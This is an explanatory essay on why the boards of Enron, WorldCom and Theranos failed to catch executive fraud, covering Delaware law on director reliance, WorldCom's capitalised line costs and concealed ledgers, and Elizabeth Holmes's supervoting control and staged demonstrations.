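# Board oversight failures at Enron, WorldCom and Theranos

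## How a board oversees managers who know more than it does

An American company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee its executives. The board chooses those executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Most directors have careers elsewhere and meet a few times a year, while the executives run the business every day and supply nearly everything the directors know about it. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. Some asymmetry is unavoidable, because companies hire managers partly for knowledge that directors lack. But at Enron, WorldCom and Theranos, executives deceived investors for years under boards that had the legal power to remove them.

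### The three companies

Enron began with pipelines and power plants and became a trader of energy contracts. In 2001 it was the seventh largest listed company in the United States, with more than $100 billion in gross revenues and over 20,000 employees, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Its executives used affiliated entities outside its accounts to make its finances look better than they were. Enron went from admired company to bankruptcy in under three months, filing on December 2, 2001. It later announced that its financial statements were unreliable and that it might have to write down its assets by up to $24 billion.

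WorldCom, a telephone and data carrier, had grown by buying other companies, including MCI in 1998, which had more than two and a half times WorldCom's revenues. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, new directors whom the board had asked to investigate, found in *Report of Investigation* (2003) that WorldCom's staff made over $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002, mostly to understate the cost of carrying traffic. WorldCom disclosed the first $3.9 billion on June 25, 2002, filed for bankruptcy within a month and wrote off about $80 billion of the stated value of its assets.

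Theranos was a private Silicon Valley company that raised more than $700 million by promising a portable machine that could run comprehensive tests on drops of blood from a finger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, alleged in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that the machine could perform only a few tests and that Theranos ran most patients' samples on other manufacturers' equipment. Its executives had told investors to expect over $100 million of revenue in 2014, but operations brought in a little more than $100,000. Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. The company closed later in 2018, and in 2022 juries convicted Holmes and the former president, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud.

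### What a board can decide, and what it sees

More large American companies are chartered in Delaware than in any other state, so its law is the usual reference. (Enron was chartered in Oregon and WorldCom in Georgia, but those states' laws are broadly similar.) Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, executives do nearly all the managing under the board's direction. The board sets long-term strategy, hires and fires the executives, and oversees the accounts. It can delegate much of this to committees of its own members.

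Lawyers would call the board's powers formal authority, meaning the legal right to make decisions, including dismissing executives, whether or not the board has the information to make them well. This authority is limited because holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. A founder who controls those votes can therefore remove the directors with the legal right to dismiss her.

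Another section of the Delaware Code gives any director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose related to the job, and a company that objects has to prove that the purpose is improper. *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, by lawyers at the firm Morris James, calls the right "almost unlimited" and says court disputes over it are rare. A director who asks for records will generally get them, but it is hard to know what to ask for.

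In practice, directors see very little. Enron's board normally met five times a year, and each full board or committee meeting lasted one to two hours. A typical director sat on three committees, so if every committee met each time, that came to 20 to 40 scheduled hours a year. Directors spent between two hours and two days preparing for a meeting, had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers, and did not routinely meet without management. WorldCom's outside directors (those who were not executives) had even less contact. They never met on their own until April 2002, when they discussed the departure of the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers.

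Directors therefore rely on people whose job is to check the numbers. The external auditor is an accounting firm, paid by the company, that gives an opinion on its financial statements. It judges them against generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the common rules for how American companies record and report their finances. Following each rule is not always enough. A federal appeals court held in 1969 that the critical test is whether the statements as a whole "fairly present" the company's position. Internal audit is a company department that checks operations and controls.

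Both bring their findings to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts, controls and auditors. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) describes the committee as "a forum separate from management" where auditors can speak candidly. WorldCom's committee met three to five times a year, for about an hour each time.

### One number, from the ledger to the boardroom

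A company's general ledger is the master record of its transactions. Accountants change it by making journal entries, and a document, such as an invoice, should support each one. On July 17, 2001, two weeks after the second quarter ended, someone on WorldCom's accounting staff made an entry of $560 million without proper support. The amount equals the operating costs that WorldCom wrongly recorded as long-lived assets for that quarter. Recording them this way turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a reported profit of $159 million. Beresford and colleagues found that staff routinely made entries of this size on a spoken or e-mailed instruction, so nobody had to forge supporting documents. They also found that many of the staff, including qualified accountants, regarded their job as simply entering numbers.

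Other groups in the finance department then had to adjust their databases to match the entry, and a team in Texas that tracked the company's physical assets did so by hand. By that quarter, employees several levels below the board knew about the problem and were voicing worries to one another. Senior executives kept the consolidated accounts to themselves, so anyone who noticed a discrepancy could be told that it was resolved in the company-wide figures. Internal audit might have uncovered the problem, because it had begun to review the costs in question. But when the controller, David Myers, learned of the review that same month, he told the employee in charge of system security to keep the auditors out of the part of the ledger that showed head-office adjustments, and the employee complied.

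Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, directed the accounting fraud. Even at an honest company, the most detail is lost at his level, where many thousands of entries become a few pages of totals. Whoever picks the categories decides whether an odd item is visible or is absorbed into a larger one.

The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, was outside this chain of command but depended on it for access. It repeatedly asked to see the computerised ledger, and WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused. They also altered some reports before handing them over, moving questionable revenue items to where they would attract less notice. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set up in 2002 to regulate auditors, requires them under *AS 2401* to seek "reasonable assurance" that financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB's *AU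 Section 316A*, an earlier standard, cautions that even a properly performed audit may miss a fraud, because fraud often involves collusion or falsified documents. Auditors can still check what an executive tells them against evidence he does not control, but Andersen relied heavily on what senior management told it. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists confirmation from third parties and documents from independent sources, along with the examination of journal entries.

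Andersen had privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, but its 2001 report to the audit committee graded every process green on a scale of green, yellow and red. There is no evidence that it told the committee about the rating or the locked ledger. The members seem not to have understood that Andersen's method involved much less testing of individual records than a traditional audit, although Andersen had apparently disclosed this. In 2002 Congress changed how information reaches audit committees. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, the audit committee of a listed company must itself appoint, pay and oversee the external auditor. The auditor must tell the committee about any alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management, and employees must have a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts. These requirements did not apply to Theranos, which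 never listed its shares.

The full board was the last to receive the information. Sullivan usually presented to it for about 30 minutes, with some 35 slides. One slide listed capital spending for the second quarter of 2001 as $2,033 million instead of $1,473 million, an overstatement of $560 million that matched the July entry. The directors had asked for cuts in capital spending and the slide showed a decline, so it gave them no obvious cause for alarm. For a meeting in May 2002, the chief operating officer, Ron Beaumont, prepared charts that separated out $2.3 billion of capital spending under the label "Corporate". This amount was the disguised costs, and Beaumont removed the breakdown at Sullivan's request.

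At WorldCom, Sullivan was involved in nearly all of these stages, which look like separate checks on an organisation chart. He directed the entries, internal audit reported to him for most purposes, his staff controlled what the external auditor saw, and he briefed the board himself.

### What the law asks of directors who rely on others

Courts are reluctant to second-guess directors. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who made a business decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Anyone who challenges the decision must overcome that presumption. To succeed on a claim of carelessness, a challenger must show gross negligence, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes as a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The guide also says that directors should review what management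 gives them critically and "not accept it blindly".

The reliance defence in section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. The defence extends to advice from outside experts if the directors believe the advice falls within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law*, 2018).

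The best-known ruling on how far a board may trust its managers is the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. The directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after two hours' consideration. They saw no documents and relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the agreement. The chief financial officer said $55 was within a fair range, but no director asked how he had arrived at the range. The court found the directors grossly negligent and rejected their defence that they had relied on what their officers told them, because a report deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance".

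However, the case is less of a threat to directors than it sounds. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* presents it as the one time Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for lack of care. The legislature soon allowed companies to exclude such damages in their charters, which is now standard, and a court would be unlikely to impose liability on the same facts today. The absence of a judgment against a board is therefore weak evidence that it did its job well. The reliance defence also works best for directors whose informant is convincing. WorldCom's directors thought Sullivan was outstanding, and he answered their questions in detail without notes.

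### Four explanations

One explanation of these failures is that the executives hid the facts too well for any board to find them. Another is that the directors heard enough to act and did nothing, which is close to what the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded about Enron. A third is that a board may have formal authority but no real way to check management, as at Theranos, where Holmes had majority voting control. Others blame the auditors, whom directors and investors relied on to test figures they could not test themselves.

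Explanations for why boards fail overlap more than their advocates tend to admit. Beresford and colleagues wrote that WorldCom's board received information that was "both false and plausible", which supports the explanation that managers deceived the board. But they also thought the board was so detached that it was likely to notice only the most flagrant fraud, and they faulted Andersen's audits.

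The disagreement is sharper over what the directors could have known at the time. If managers mainly concealed the problems, the board's papers should contain little that would have troubled a careful reader. Concealment is also a more plausible explanation if someone with access to the ledger discovered the problems than if an outsider did so from published figures. People who think the directors ignored warnings, or lacked the skill to recognise them, tend to recommend more expert and more independent directors. Enron is a difficult case for that remedy because its audit committee chairman was a former accounting professor.

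## WorldCom and the view that directors cannot find what is hidden

Herbert Winokur, who chaired the Enron board's finance committee, was one of five current or former directors who testified before the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on May 7, 2002. He called Enron's collapse a reminder of the limits of a director's role, which he described as "a part-time job". He argued that nobody could criticise the directors for "failing to address or remedy problems that had been concealed from us".

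Winokur's defence has three premises, which his colleagues elaborated. One is that directors lack the time to check things themselves. John Duncan, the former executive committee chairman, pointed out that Enron had more than 200 lawyers writing contracts and more than 400 accountants keeping the daily books. Robert Jaedicke, the former audit committee chairman, quoted the investor Warren Buffett, who had written that an audit committee that meets for a few hours several times a year will not catch what the outside auditors miss.

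Another premise is legal. Jaedicke told the senators that the directors had made decisions from summary reports and company records "upon which we were entitled to rely", and the reliance defence in corporate law gives him a good deal of support. The remaining premise is that people cannot act on facts they do not have. On this point Jaedicke quoted Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had told Congress that when he sat on audit committees he did not know what questions to ask a chief financial officer to find out what was wrong, "and he was not about to tell me".

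If directors cannot find what is hidden, a deceived board is not to blame. WorldCom fits this view much better than Enron, whose directors had approved some of the arrangements that later brought it down. Nobody asked WorldCom's directors to approve the fraud, and the false entries were meant to make the company's figures look ordinary.

### How the fraud worked

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, what it paid to carry calls and data. For a call from Chicago to Paris, it might owe a local phone company at one end and a French carrier at the other. Line costs made up about half of its total expenses from 1999 to 2001, and analysts watched them closely as a percentage of revenue. WorldCom consistently reported about 42%. Beresford and colleagues found that without the false entries the figure would have been around 50% in 2001.

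The executives began with accruals. Bills from other carriers could take months to arrive, so WorldCom had to estimate them, count the estimate as an expense at once and record an accrual for the amount it expected to pay. If the bills were lower than estimated, it could release the excess, which reduced that quarter's reported expenses. For example, if WorldCom had set aside $100 million and later found that it needed only $92 million, it could properly release $8 million, raising that quarter's pre-tax profit by the same amount.

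In 1999 and 2000, finance executives ordered accruals released without checking whether they were too large. They also saved genuine excesses for bad quarters and drew on accruals meant for other expenses. After the last quarter of 1999, the controller, David Myers, told a subordinate to release about $300 million because profit margins on international service were unacceptable. The subordinate asked to see the analysis. Myers said he would provide it later because WorldCom was reporting its earnings the next day. The larger of the two resulting entries was for $239 million, and the only support on file for it was a Post-it note with the amount written on it.

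The releases grew from $40 million for the second quarter of 1999 to $828 million for the third quarter of 2000, and totaled $3.3 billion. But a company can release an accrual only once, and by the end of 2000 WorldCom had nearly run out of accruals to release.

WorldCom also had a real business problem. It had signed long leases for network capacity because it expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. Traffic grew much more slowly, and penalties made the leases expensive to cancel. Early in 2001, Myers and the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, demanded a plan to bring line costs back to 41% of revenue, a level WorldCom had reached a year earlier only by releasing accruals. Employees who worked on the plan called it pure fantasy. On April 17 Tom Bosley, who ran US operations, wrote that his group had "turned over all the rocks" and could not reach the target. Nine days later WorldCom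 announced line costs of 42% of revenue.

Most of the difference came from capitalisation, which means recording a cost as an asset and spreading it over later years. A company can capitalise a new cable that will carry traffic for years, but not the running costs of a network. In July 2000 a manager suggested capitalising line costs. Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, replied that he "can't see a logical path" to it, and he and Myers rejected the idea because accounting rules did not allow it. WorldCom's own policy also prohibited it. But they went along when Sullivan adopted it in 2001, and WorldCom capitalised $3.5 billion of line costs over five quarters.

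WorldCom turned a loss in the second quarter of 2001 into a profit by moving $560 million from expenses to assets, but it still had to pay the full amount. The cost would have appeared in later years as depreciation, although Sullivan's comments suggested that he planned to hide it in a large restructuring charge in 2002.

The same quarter's entries also lowered the reported ratio of line costs to revenue. Staff relabelled another $50 million of line costs as administrative expenses, which did not change profit but brought the total cut in line costs to $610 million. WorldCom reported line costs of $3.73 billion, or 42% of revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $8.9 billion. Without the cut, line costs would have been $4.34 billion, or about 49% of revenue.

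Capitalisation turned a loss into a profit in three of the five quarters. The figures below reverse only the capitalisation, so they still include WorldCom's other false entries.

| Quarter | Line costs capitalised | Pre-tax result without capitalisation | Pre-tax result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2001 | $560 million | −$401 million | $159 million |
| Fourth quarter 2001 | $841 million | −$440 million | $401 million |
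| First quarter 2002 | $818 million | −$578 million | $240 million |

The executives also inflated revenue, on a smaller scale. WorldCom had promised investors double-digit growth. For many quarters, finance staff compared actual revenue with the target after the quarter had ended and looked for entries to cover the gap. Handwritten notes from 1999 and 2000 show the calculation. By 2001 the exercise was called "Close the Gap" and included a running tally of accounting "opportunities". Most of the questionable items went into accounts called Corporate Unallocated, which were separate from the sales divisions' results. Revenue in these accounts jumped in the last month of a quarter, and jumped most when the business was furthest behind its target.

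Beresford and colleagues identified $958 million of improperly recorded revenue, and their accounting advisers questioned another $1.1 billion. Without the revenue recorded in its Corporate Unallocated accounts, WorldCom would have missed double-digit growth in six of the twelve quarters from 1999 to 2001.

The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, knew about at least some of this. Sullivan told him in a June 2001 voicemail that the latest revenue report already had "accounting fluff" in it, which was "disguising what is going on" in the underlying business. Beresford and colleagues had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the capitalised line costs, and they could not interview him or Sullivan. In 2005 a jury convicted Ebbers of fraud and conspiracy, with Sullivan as the main witness against him.

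### Why the board's figures looked normal

WorldCom started from the line costs it wanted to report and calculated backwards to the amount it had to capitalise. Sanjeev Sethi, who ran the group that reported capital spending, had concluded this by the middle of 2001. When the board later asked Sullivan to justify the entries, he wrote a two-page paper about unused network capacity, but his explanation did not match the amounts. The entries' only consistent effect was to keep reported line costs at 42% of revenue.

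This is why the directors' papers were so unhelpful. Line costs usually appeared as one of about ten items in a summary of results, and a table comparing quarters gave the ratio. The executives adjusted the ratio every quarter to keep it steady, so directors did not see the sudden change that a more careless fraud might have produced. Total line costs did fall, by about 9% in the second quarter of 2001 and 5% in the fourth, but management was supposed to be cutting costs, so the decline looked like success.

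A slide that Sullivan usually showed the board, comparing actual results with budget, could have exposed the fraud. By the summer of 2001, capitalisation had pushed reported line costs well below budget. That September, the budget group was told to cut the 2001 line cost budget retroactively by $2.7 billion, which eliminated the gap.

Beresford and colleagues thought the 42% was the most suspicious figure in the board's papers, and called its steadiness "a striking coincidence in a fluctuating business environment". This is a fair point, but a steady ratio looks odd only to someone who knows that prices were falling and that WorldCom was paying for capacity it could not use. Even Andersen was reassured by the steadiness. A director who had asked about the ratio would have put the question to Sullivan, who was good at answering questions.

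Ebbers and Sullivan made sure that few people inside the company saw its full financial information. In 1999 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, asked for the monthly revenue report for a project for Ebbers. Sullivan told the executive who held it, "Do not give her the total picture". In September 2000 Myers assured Sullivan that his staff had stopped producing a line cost report that showed head-office adjustments. The group that tracked capital spending kept two versions of its monthly report, one with the capitalised line costs and one without, and circulated only the second widely. As a result, hardly anyone saw both the true figures that went to operating managers and the false ones that went to directors.

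Ebbers's part lay more in how he organized the company and in his temper. He kept the company's lawyers in separate groups, none of them near headquarters. The lawyer who advised the board worked in St. Louis and reported to Ebbers. He knew how strongly Ebbers felt about controlling discussions, so he did not regularly consult the general counsel. Ebbers reportedly called a proposed code of conduct a "colossal waste of time". Lower-level employees learned not to ask questions. When one of them brought Yates a large discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw him out of the window if he showed it to the auditors.

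The directors did hear about accounting risk from outside the company. After the Enron story broke, Sullivan told them that WorldCom's accounting was conservative and that WorldCom was not like Enron.

### What the special committee found

Beresford and colleagues asked whether the board knew about the false accounting and, if not, whether it should have detected it. They found no evidence that any director other than Ebbers and Sullivan knew. They also searched the board's papers for red flags and found none that they thought would have made a reasonable director suspect these practices. The papers contained about as much detail as the investigators believed most well-run boards received at the time.

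The investigators had no earlier ties to the company and criticized the directors harshly in other respects, so a whitewash is unlikely. But they had no access to Sullivan, Myers or Andersen's staff, and the directors they did interview had good reason to say they knew nothing. The directors' stock purchases are better evidence, because people who suspected a multibillion-dollar fraud would be very unlikely to buy the company's shares. One member of the audit committee bought a substantial amount of WorldCom stock the day after Ebbers officially resigned in the spring of 2002, and a member of the compensation committee bought more in the following weeks.

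One document fits the finding less well. Ron Beaumont, the chief operating officer, prepared two slides that referred to Close the Gap for a board meeting on June 7, 2001. They showed that ordinary operations had so far produced $48 million of revenue growth in the quarter, against a projected $230 million, and listed some of the "opportunities" to make up the difference. Beresford and colleagues could not confirm that anyone showed these slides, and they thought a director would probably have read the list as sales efforts. Still, they conceded that the slides could have led someone to ask how WorldCom kept hitting its earnings targets when its operations were so far short.

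The committee was scathing about the board's oversight. Ebbers controlled the agenda, the discussions and the decisions. Most directors came from companies he had bought, and they had grown used to deferring to him. At a meeting in September 2000, he proposed splitting WorldCom's stock so that its slow-growing businesses would trade separately. One director, James Allen, compared this to hiding "manure in the closet", where it would still smell. The board later approved the plan unanimously. On another occasion, Ebbers told the board something that two directors considered an outright lie, but one said nothing and the other backed him up to spare him embarrassment.

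The audit committee was particularly weak. It met for three to five hours a year, although WorldCom had bought dozens of companies and never properly combined their accounting systems. The committee reviewed the annual list of internal audits but had little say in what they covered, and until 2002 the internal audit department generally did not examine financial reporting. The department was also small, with one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. WorldCom's revenue per auditor was more than three times theirs.

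### The loans to Ebbers

The board's handling of Ebbers's personal finances is harder to defend than anything it did about the accounts, because it had most of the facts about his finances.

Ebbers had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from banks to buy assets including timberland, a yacht builder and the largest working cattle ranch in Canada. Much of the debt was secured by his WorldCom shares. As the share price fell from $62 in June 1999 to about $30 in September 2000, the banks made margin calls, demanding more collateral or early repayment. On September 6, 2000, the compensation committee agreed that WorldCom would lend Ebbers $50 million. It set no interest rate, repayment date or security. Lawyers drafted the loan documents about two months after Ebbers received the money.

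The committee did not mention the loan at the next two board meetings. The full board learned of it in mid-November, two days after WorldCom disclosed it to the public, and ratified it without opposition. WorldCom then made more loans to Ebbers and guaranteed his debts to Bank of America. By April 2002 he owed the company about $408 million, including interest. It charged him close to the lowest rate at which it could borrow. It had no legally secure claim on any of his assets until 2002, and by then his shares were no longer worth enough to cover the debt.

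Ebbers also spent some of the money, probably between $12 million and $33 million, on his boat-building business and rice farms, although he had agreed to use it to repay debts secured on his shares. When the committee found out, it accepted his explanation that the businesses needed the cash to keep their value.

The directors reasoned that a forced sale by such a prominent chief executive would hurt the share price. Some trusted him to repay, and some said the company had already paid out the money by the time they heard. Beresford and colleagues called the episode "a 19-month sequence of terrible decisions". They worried most about its effect on Ebbers's motives. Daily pressure from his lenders gave him a strong reason to do whatever would hold up the share price in the short term, and the board knew about that pressure.

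Stiles Kellett, the chairman of the compensation committee, had his own conflict of interest. In the spring of 2001, while WorldCom was supporting Ebbers's debts, Kellett arranged with him to lease a company jet. Beresford and colleagues judged the price to be below the market rate. Neither man told the rest of the board about the lease. Kellett resigned after it became known in August 2002.

Beresford and colleagues said they had no basis for deciding whether the loans caused the fraud. The loans did not start the false accounting, because WorldCom had already made about $1.7 billion of improper accrual releases for the quarters up to mid-2000, before the committee approved the first loan. The loans may still have made Ebbers more desperate to keep the share price up.

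### Two other verdicts

Two other investigators examined the same board in 2003. The bankruptcy court appointed Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, to investigate WorldCom's management. In *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2003), Thornburgh concentrated on matters other than the accounting fraud to avoid interfering with the criminal investigations. He therefore spent much of his time on decisions the directors had made themselves.

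Thornburgh summarised the results for the Senate in *Statement of Dick Thornburgh, WorldCom Bankruptcy Examiner* (2003). The board had approved several multibillion-dollar acquisitions after 30 minutes or less of discussion, without any documents about the terms. Ebbers and Sullivan were the only members of the committee that priced the company's debt, and the board had let them issue more than $25 billion of it in four years. Many directors and officers told Thornburgh that they had been uneasy about things Ebbers or Sullivan did, but he found no evidence that any of them had tried to stop it.

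The directors did not suspect false accounting, but some of them believed Ebbers and Sullivan were making bad decisions and kept it to themselves. Thornburgh thought the lack of controls did not directly explain the fraud, but fostered a culture in which the fraud could grow.

Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, was WorldCom's court-appointed monitor. In *Restoring Trust*, Breeden (2003) came closest to endorsing Winokur's defence. He wrote that the outside directors had "little if any chance of detecting the fraud", given deliberate fraud by insiders, weak controls and an ineffectual auditor. But he also wrote that boards share the blame if executives manage to keep them in the dark.

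The two statements are compatible because the first is about what directors could see from their position, and the second is about how they came to be in that position. Breeden held that WorldCom had "no checks and balances", even though its board satisfied most of the formal standards of the day. He also went further than the other investigators on causes, arguing that decisions about executive pay did more than anything else to lay the foundations for the fraud.

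One of Breeden's examples bears directly on concealment. In 2000 the board approved $238 million in bonuses to keep key employees from leaving, and let Ebbers decide who got them. Breeden thought this helped Ebbers and Sullivan buy loyalty just as the false reporting was growing. Sullivan received $10 million under the programme. Beresford and colleagues found that he then gave $20,000 to each of seven managers, including Myers and Yates. The recipients said he had asked for nothing in return.

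### Whether ignorance excuses the board

WorldCom's record supports Winokur's premises less well than it supports his conclusion about what directors could see.

The argument that directors have limited time is the weakest. Between October 2000 and April 2002, the compensation committee discussed WorldCom's financial arrangements with Ebbers 26 times. At 13 of those meetings, his finances were the only subject recorded in the minutes. Max Bobbitt, a committee member, also chaired the audit committee, which met far less often. These directors could find time for matters they thought were urgent, which included Ebbers's margin calls but not the accounts.

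The argument that directors relied on others is stronger as a legal defense than as an account of sensible oversight. Directors have to rely on other people, and Sullivan had an excellent reputation and had won an award from *CFO Magazine* in 1998. But reliance protects against fraud only if the sources are independent of one another, and WorldCom's internal auditors reported to Sullivan for most purposes. The audit committee could have objected to that arrangement without knowing about any false entries.

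The directors could not act on entries that were concealed from them, but they had some control over how hard the facts were to conceal. By the end of 2001, employees who handled the company's asset records were refusing to make the entries. They told Beresford and colleagues that they had nowhere to take their complaints, since their own managers were involved and internal audit answered to Sullivan. The board had set up no way for employees to reach it and had very little contact with anyone below Ebbers and Sullivan, so it depended on the two men for information about their own conduct.

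The executives rewrote a budget retroactively, which they would not have needed to do if the board could never have noticed the difference. This suggests that a more inquisitive board would have been a threat to them.

A better board might still have missed the fraud. Many employees feared for their jobs, and some might have stayed silent even with a hotline to call. The board's generosity to Ebbers gave them little reason to think it would side with them. Operating managers who knew much more than the directors saw odd figures and did not connect them with wrongdoing. Beresford and colleagues acknowledged that WorldCom's directors were "far from unique" among large companies in having so little contact with staff. Anyone who faults them for this must also fault many boards whose executives happened to be honest.

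WorldCom's internal audit department began to look at financial matters in late 2001 and early 2002. Two of its first audits found serious problems, including an audit of capital spending that exposed the capitalised line costs. The department was small, had a limited budget, and did this work while Sullivan was discouraging it. Anyone who could ask the accounting staff for the documents behind an entry could find the fraud much more easily than someone who only read slides. The audit committee could have asked for such an audit in any year.

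The defence excuses directors who looked at the 42% and saw nothing wrong, an understandable mistake that most people in their position would have made, but it does not excuse the board for leaving Ebbers and Sullivan in control of nearly everything it learned. Breeden aimed his remedies at this second failing. He recommended that the board meet at least eight times a year, that directors visit the company's facilities on their own, and that they see the chief financial officer and the general counsel without the chief executive at least once a year. Beresford and colleagues said they could not know whether an active board would have prevented the fraud or found it sooner, but that this one "did not give itself enough of a chance".

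## Theranos and the view that the board had no real power to check

WorldCom's directors had the power to remove Bernard Ebbers, and he left in April 2002 after they lost confidence in him. Theranos's directors had less power over Elizabeth Holmes, who was the founder, chief executive and chairman of the board, and who from 2014 held more than 99% of the shareholders' votes. People who explain the failure structurally think her control was the main reason for it, because a board cannot oversee someone who can dismiss it, whatever its members know or suspect.

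Because Theranos was a Delaware corporation, Holmes could have responded to being dismissed by using her majority to remove the directors by written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbade it. She could then have appointed directors who would give her the job back. Directors who expected this would have had little reason to try to dismiss her. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, said that a chief executive in this position can replace the board before it fires her, according to MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders?*

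Voting control also shapes a board long before any confrontation. The founder chooses the directors and is unlikely to pick people who doubt her. She and her staff then supply nearly everything the directors learn about the company.

### How Holmes came to hold 99% of the votes

The SEC's *Complaint* (2018) dates the change to early 2014. Theranos had about $30 million in cash and short-term securities in late 2013, enough for a few months. It needed to sell a lot of new shares, which would have reduced Holmes's percentage of the company. She persuaded the board and the shareholders to approve a resolution that split the existing stock five for one and created Class B shares, which carried 100 votes each and which only Holmes could hold. Shareholders had a few days to consider the proposal. Afterwards she owned just over half of the shares and controlled over 99% of the votes.

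The jump to 99% matters less than it seems because a founder with a majority of the votes already wins any ordinary vote. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 51. At one vote per share, she has 51% of the votes. If each of her shares carries 100 votes instead, she has 5,100 of 5,149 votes, or 99%, but the result of an ordinary vote is the same.

The new shares protected Holmes against dilution. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares, each with 100 votes, has 100*f* / (1 + 99*f*) of the total vote, which is more than half whenever *f* is above 1/101. In principle, Theranos could have sold new shares to investors until Holmes owned about 1% of the company, and she would still have outvoted everyone else combined.

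Theranos defended the change, telling MedCity News that Holmes already owned a controlling stake, that shareholders had been fully informed, and that the plan had required approval from a majority of the shares held by people independent of her. One shareholder disputed reports that the vote was unanimous, telling the *Forbes* columnist Peter Cohan that he had never signed a consent form.

If Theranos was right about Holmes's earlier stake, she could have removed her directors before 2014 too, and the supervoting shares, which the board approved, only made her position permanent. Holmes needed new money within months, so the directors probably had more leverage over her that winter than at any later time. In its account, the SEC mentions no condition that they attached to their approval.

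### Who sat on the board

Reingold (2015), in *Theranos' board*, reviewed the twelve directors on the day the *Wall Street Journal* first questioned the company's technology. They included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and a former secretary of defense, William Perry. Sam Nunn and Bill Frist had been senators. Gary Roughead was a retired admiral and James Mattis a retired Marine general. Dick Kovacevich had run the bank Wells Fargo, and Riley Bechtel had run the construction company Bechtel. William Foege was a retired epidemiologist who had directed the federal Centers for Disease Control. Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, held the other two seats.

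Reingold counted six retired officials with no medical or technology experience and an average age of 80. This is a little unfair to Perry, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had founded an electronics company. Frist, a surgeon, was the only director who still had a medical license. No director had formal expertise in accounting, auditing or law, although Kovacevich presumably understood financial statements. Reingold concluded that Theranos had chosen its directors for their government connections rather than their knowledge of blood testing.

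Two weeks later, Theranos disclosed that it had cut this board from twelve members to five in July, as Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology*. The five were Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and David Boies, who was also the company's outside lawyer. Shultz, Kissinger and several others moved to an advisory board, which had no authority. Holmes said the change formalized how the company had already operated for several years. If that was true, most of the famous directors had lacked real power for some time.

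The remaining directors had few people to turn to inside the company. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani were Theranos's only senior managing executives from 2009 until Balwani left in 2016, and it was Holmes who dealt with the board. The two were a couple for nearly all of that time.

### What Theranos's machine did, and what Holmes said it did

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld both executives' convictions in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the fullest judicial account of the fraud. Theranos developed about 300 laboratory tests for small blood samples, but only twelve ever ran on the Edison, the only Theranos device that tested patients' blood.

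The Edison's design limited it to one type of test, immunochemistry, which uses antibodies to detect a substance, and to one sample at a time. Theranos was working on a successor called the miniLab that was meant to do much more, but it was not ready when Theranos began offering tests in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013. Two months before the launch, according to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' analyzers to accept blood from a finger. At its height, Theranos ran 12 tests on its own device and 50 to 60 on the modified machines. It ran more than 100 others on standard laboratory equipment or sent them to outside laboratories.

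Theranos invited important guests, including investors, to have their fingers pricked in a room with an Edison or a miniLab, and led them to believe that the device was analyzing their blood. The Ninth Circuit describes the device as running a "null protocol" instead, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on commercial machines. Holmes also had employees set out rows of miniLabs in a clinical laboratory room that Walgreens executives toured, though Theranos could use those devices only for research.

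A cautious investor could try the service as a customer by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. The SEC alleged that when potential investors did this, Holmes told employees to remove from the order any test that Theranos could not perform on blood from a finger prick.

Theranos weakened a regulatory check in a similar way. Federal rules require laboratories to undergo proficiency testing, a neutral check of their accuracy. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these checks on commercial machines while it ran patients' samples on its own devices. When the laboratory ran the same tests on both types of machine, the results differed significantly.

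Holmes also used other companies' reputations to make Theranos look credible. In April 2010 she e-mailed Walgreens three favorable reports on Theranos's technology bearing the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), she called them "independent due diligence reports" from those companies. At trial she admitted she had added the logos herself. Representatives of the companies testified that they had neither validated the technology nor authorized the use of their logos, and Pfizer already had its own doubts. Investors later received reports with drug companies' logos as well.

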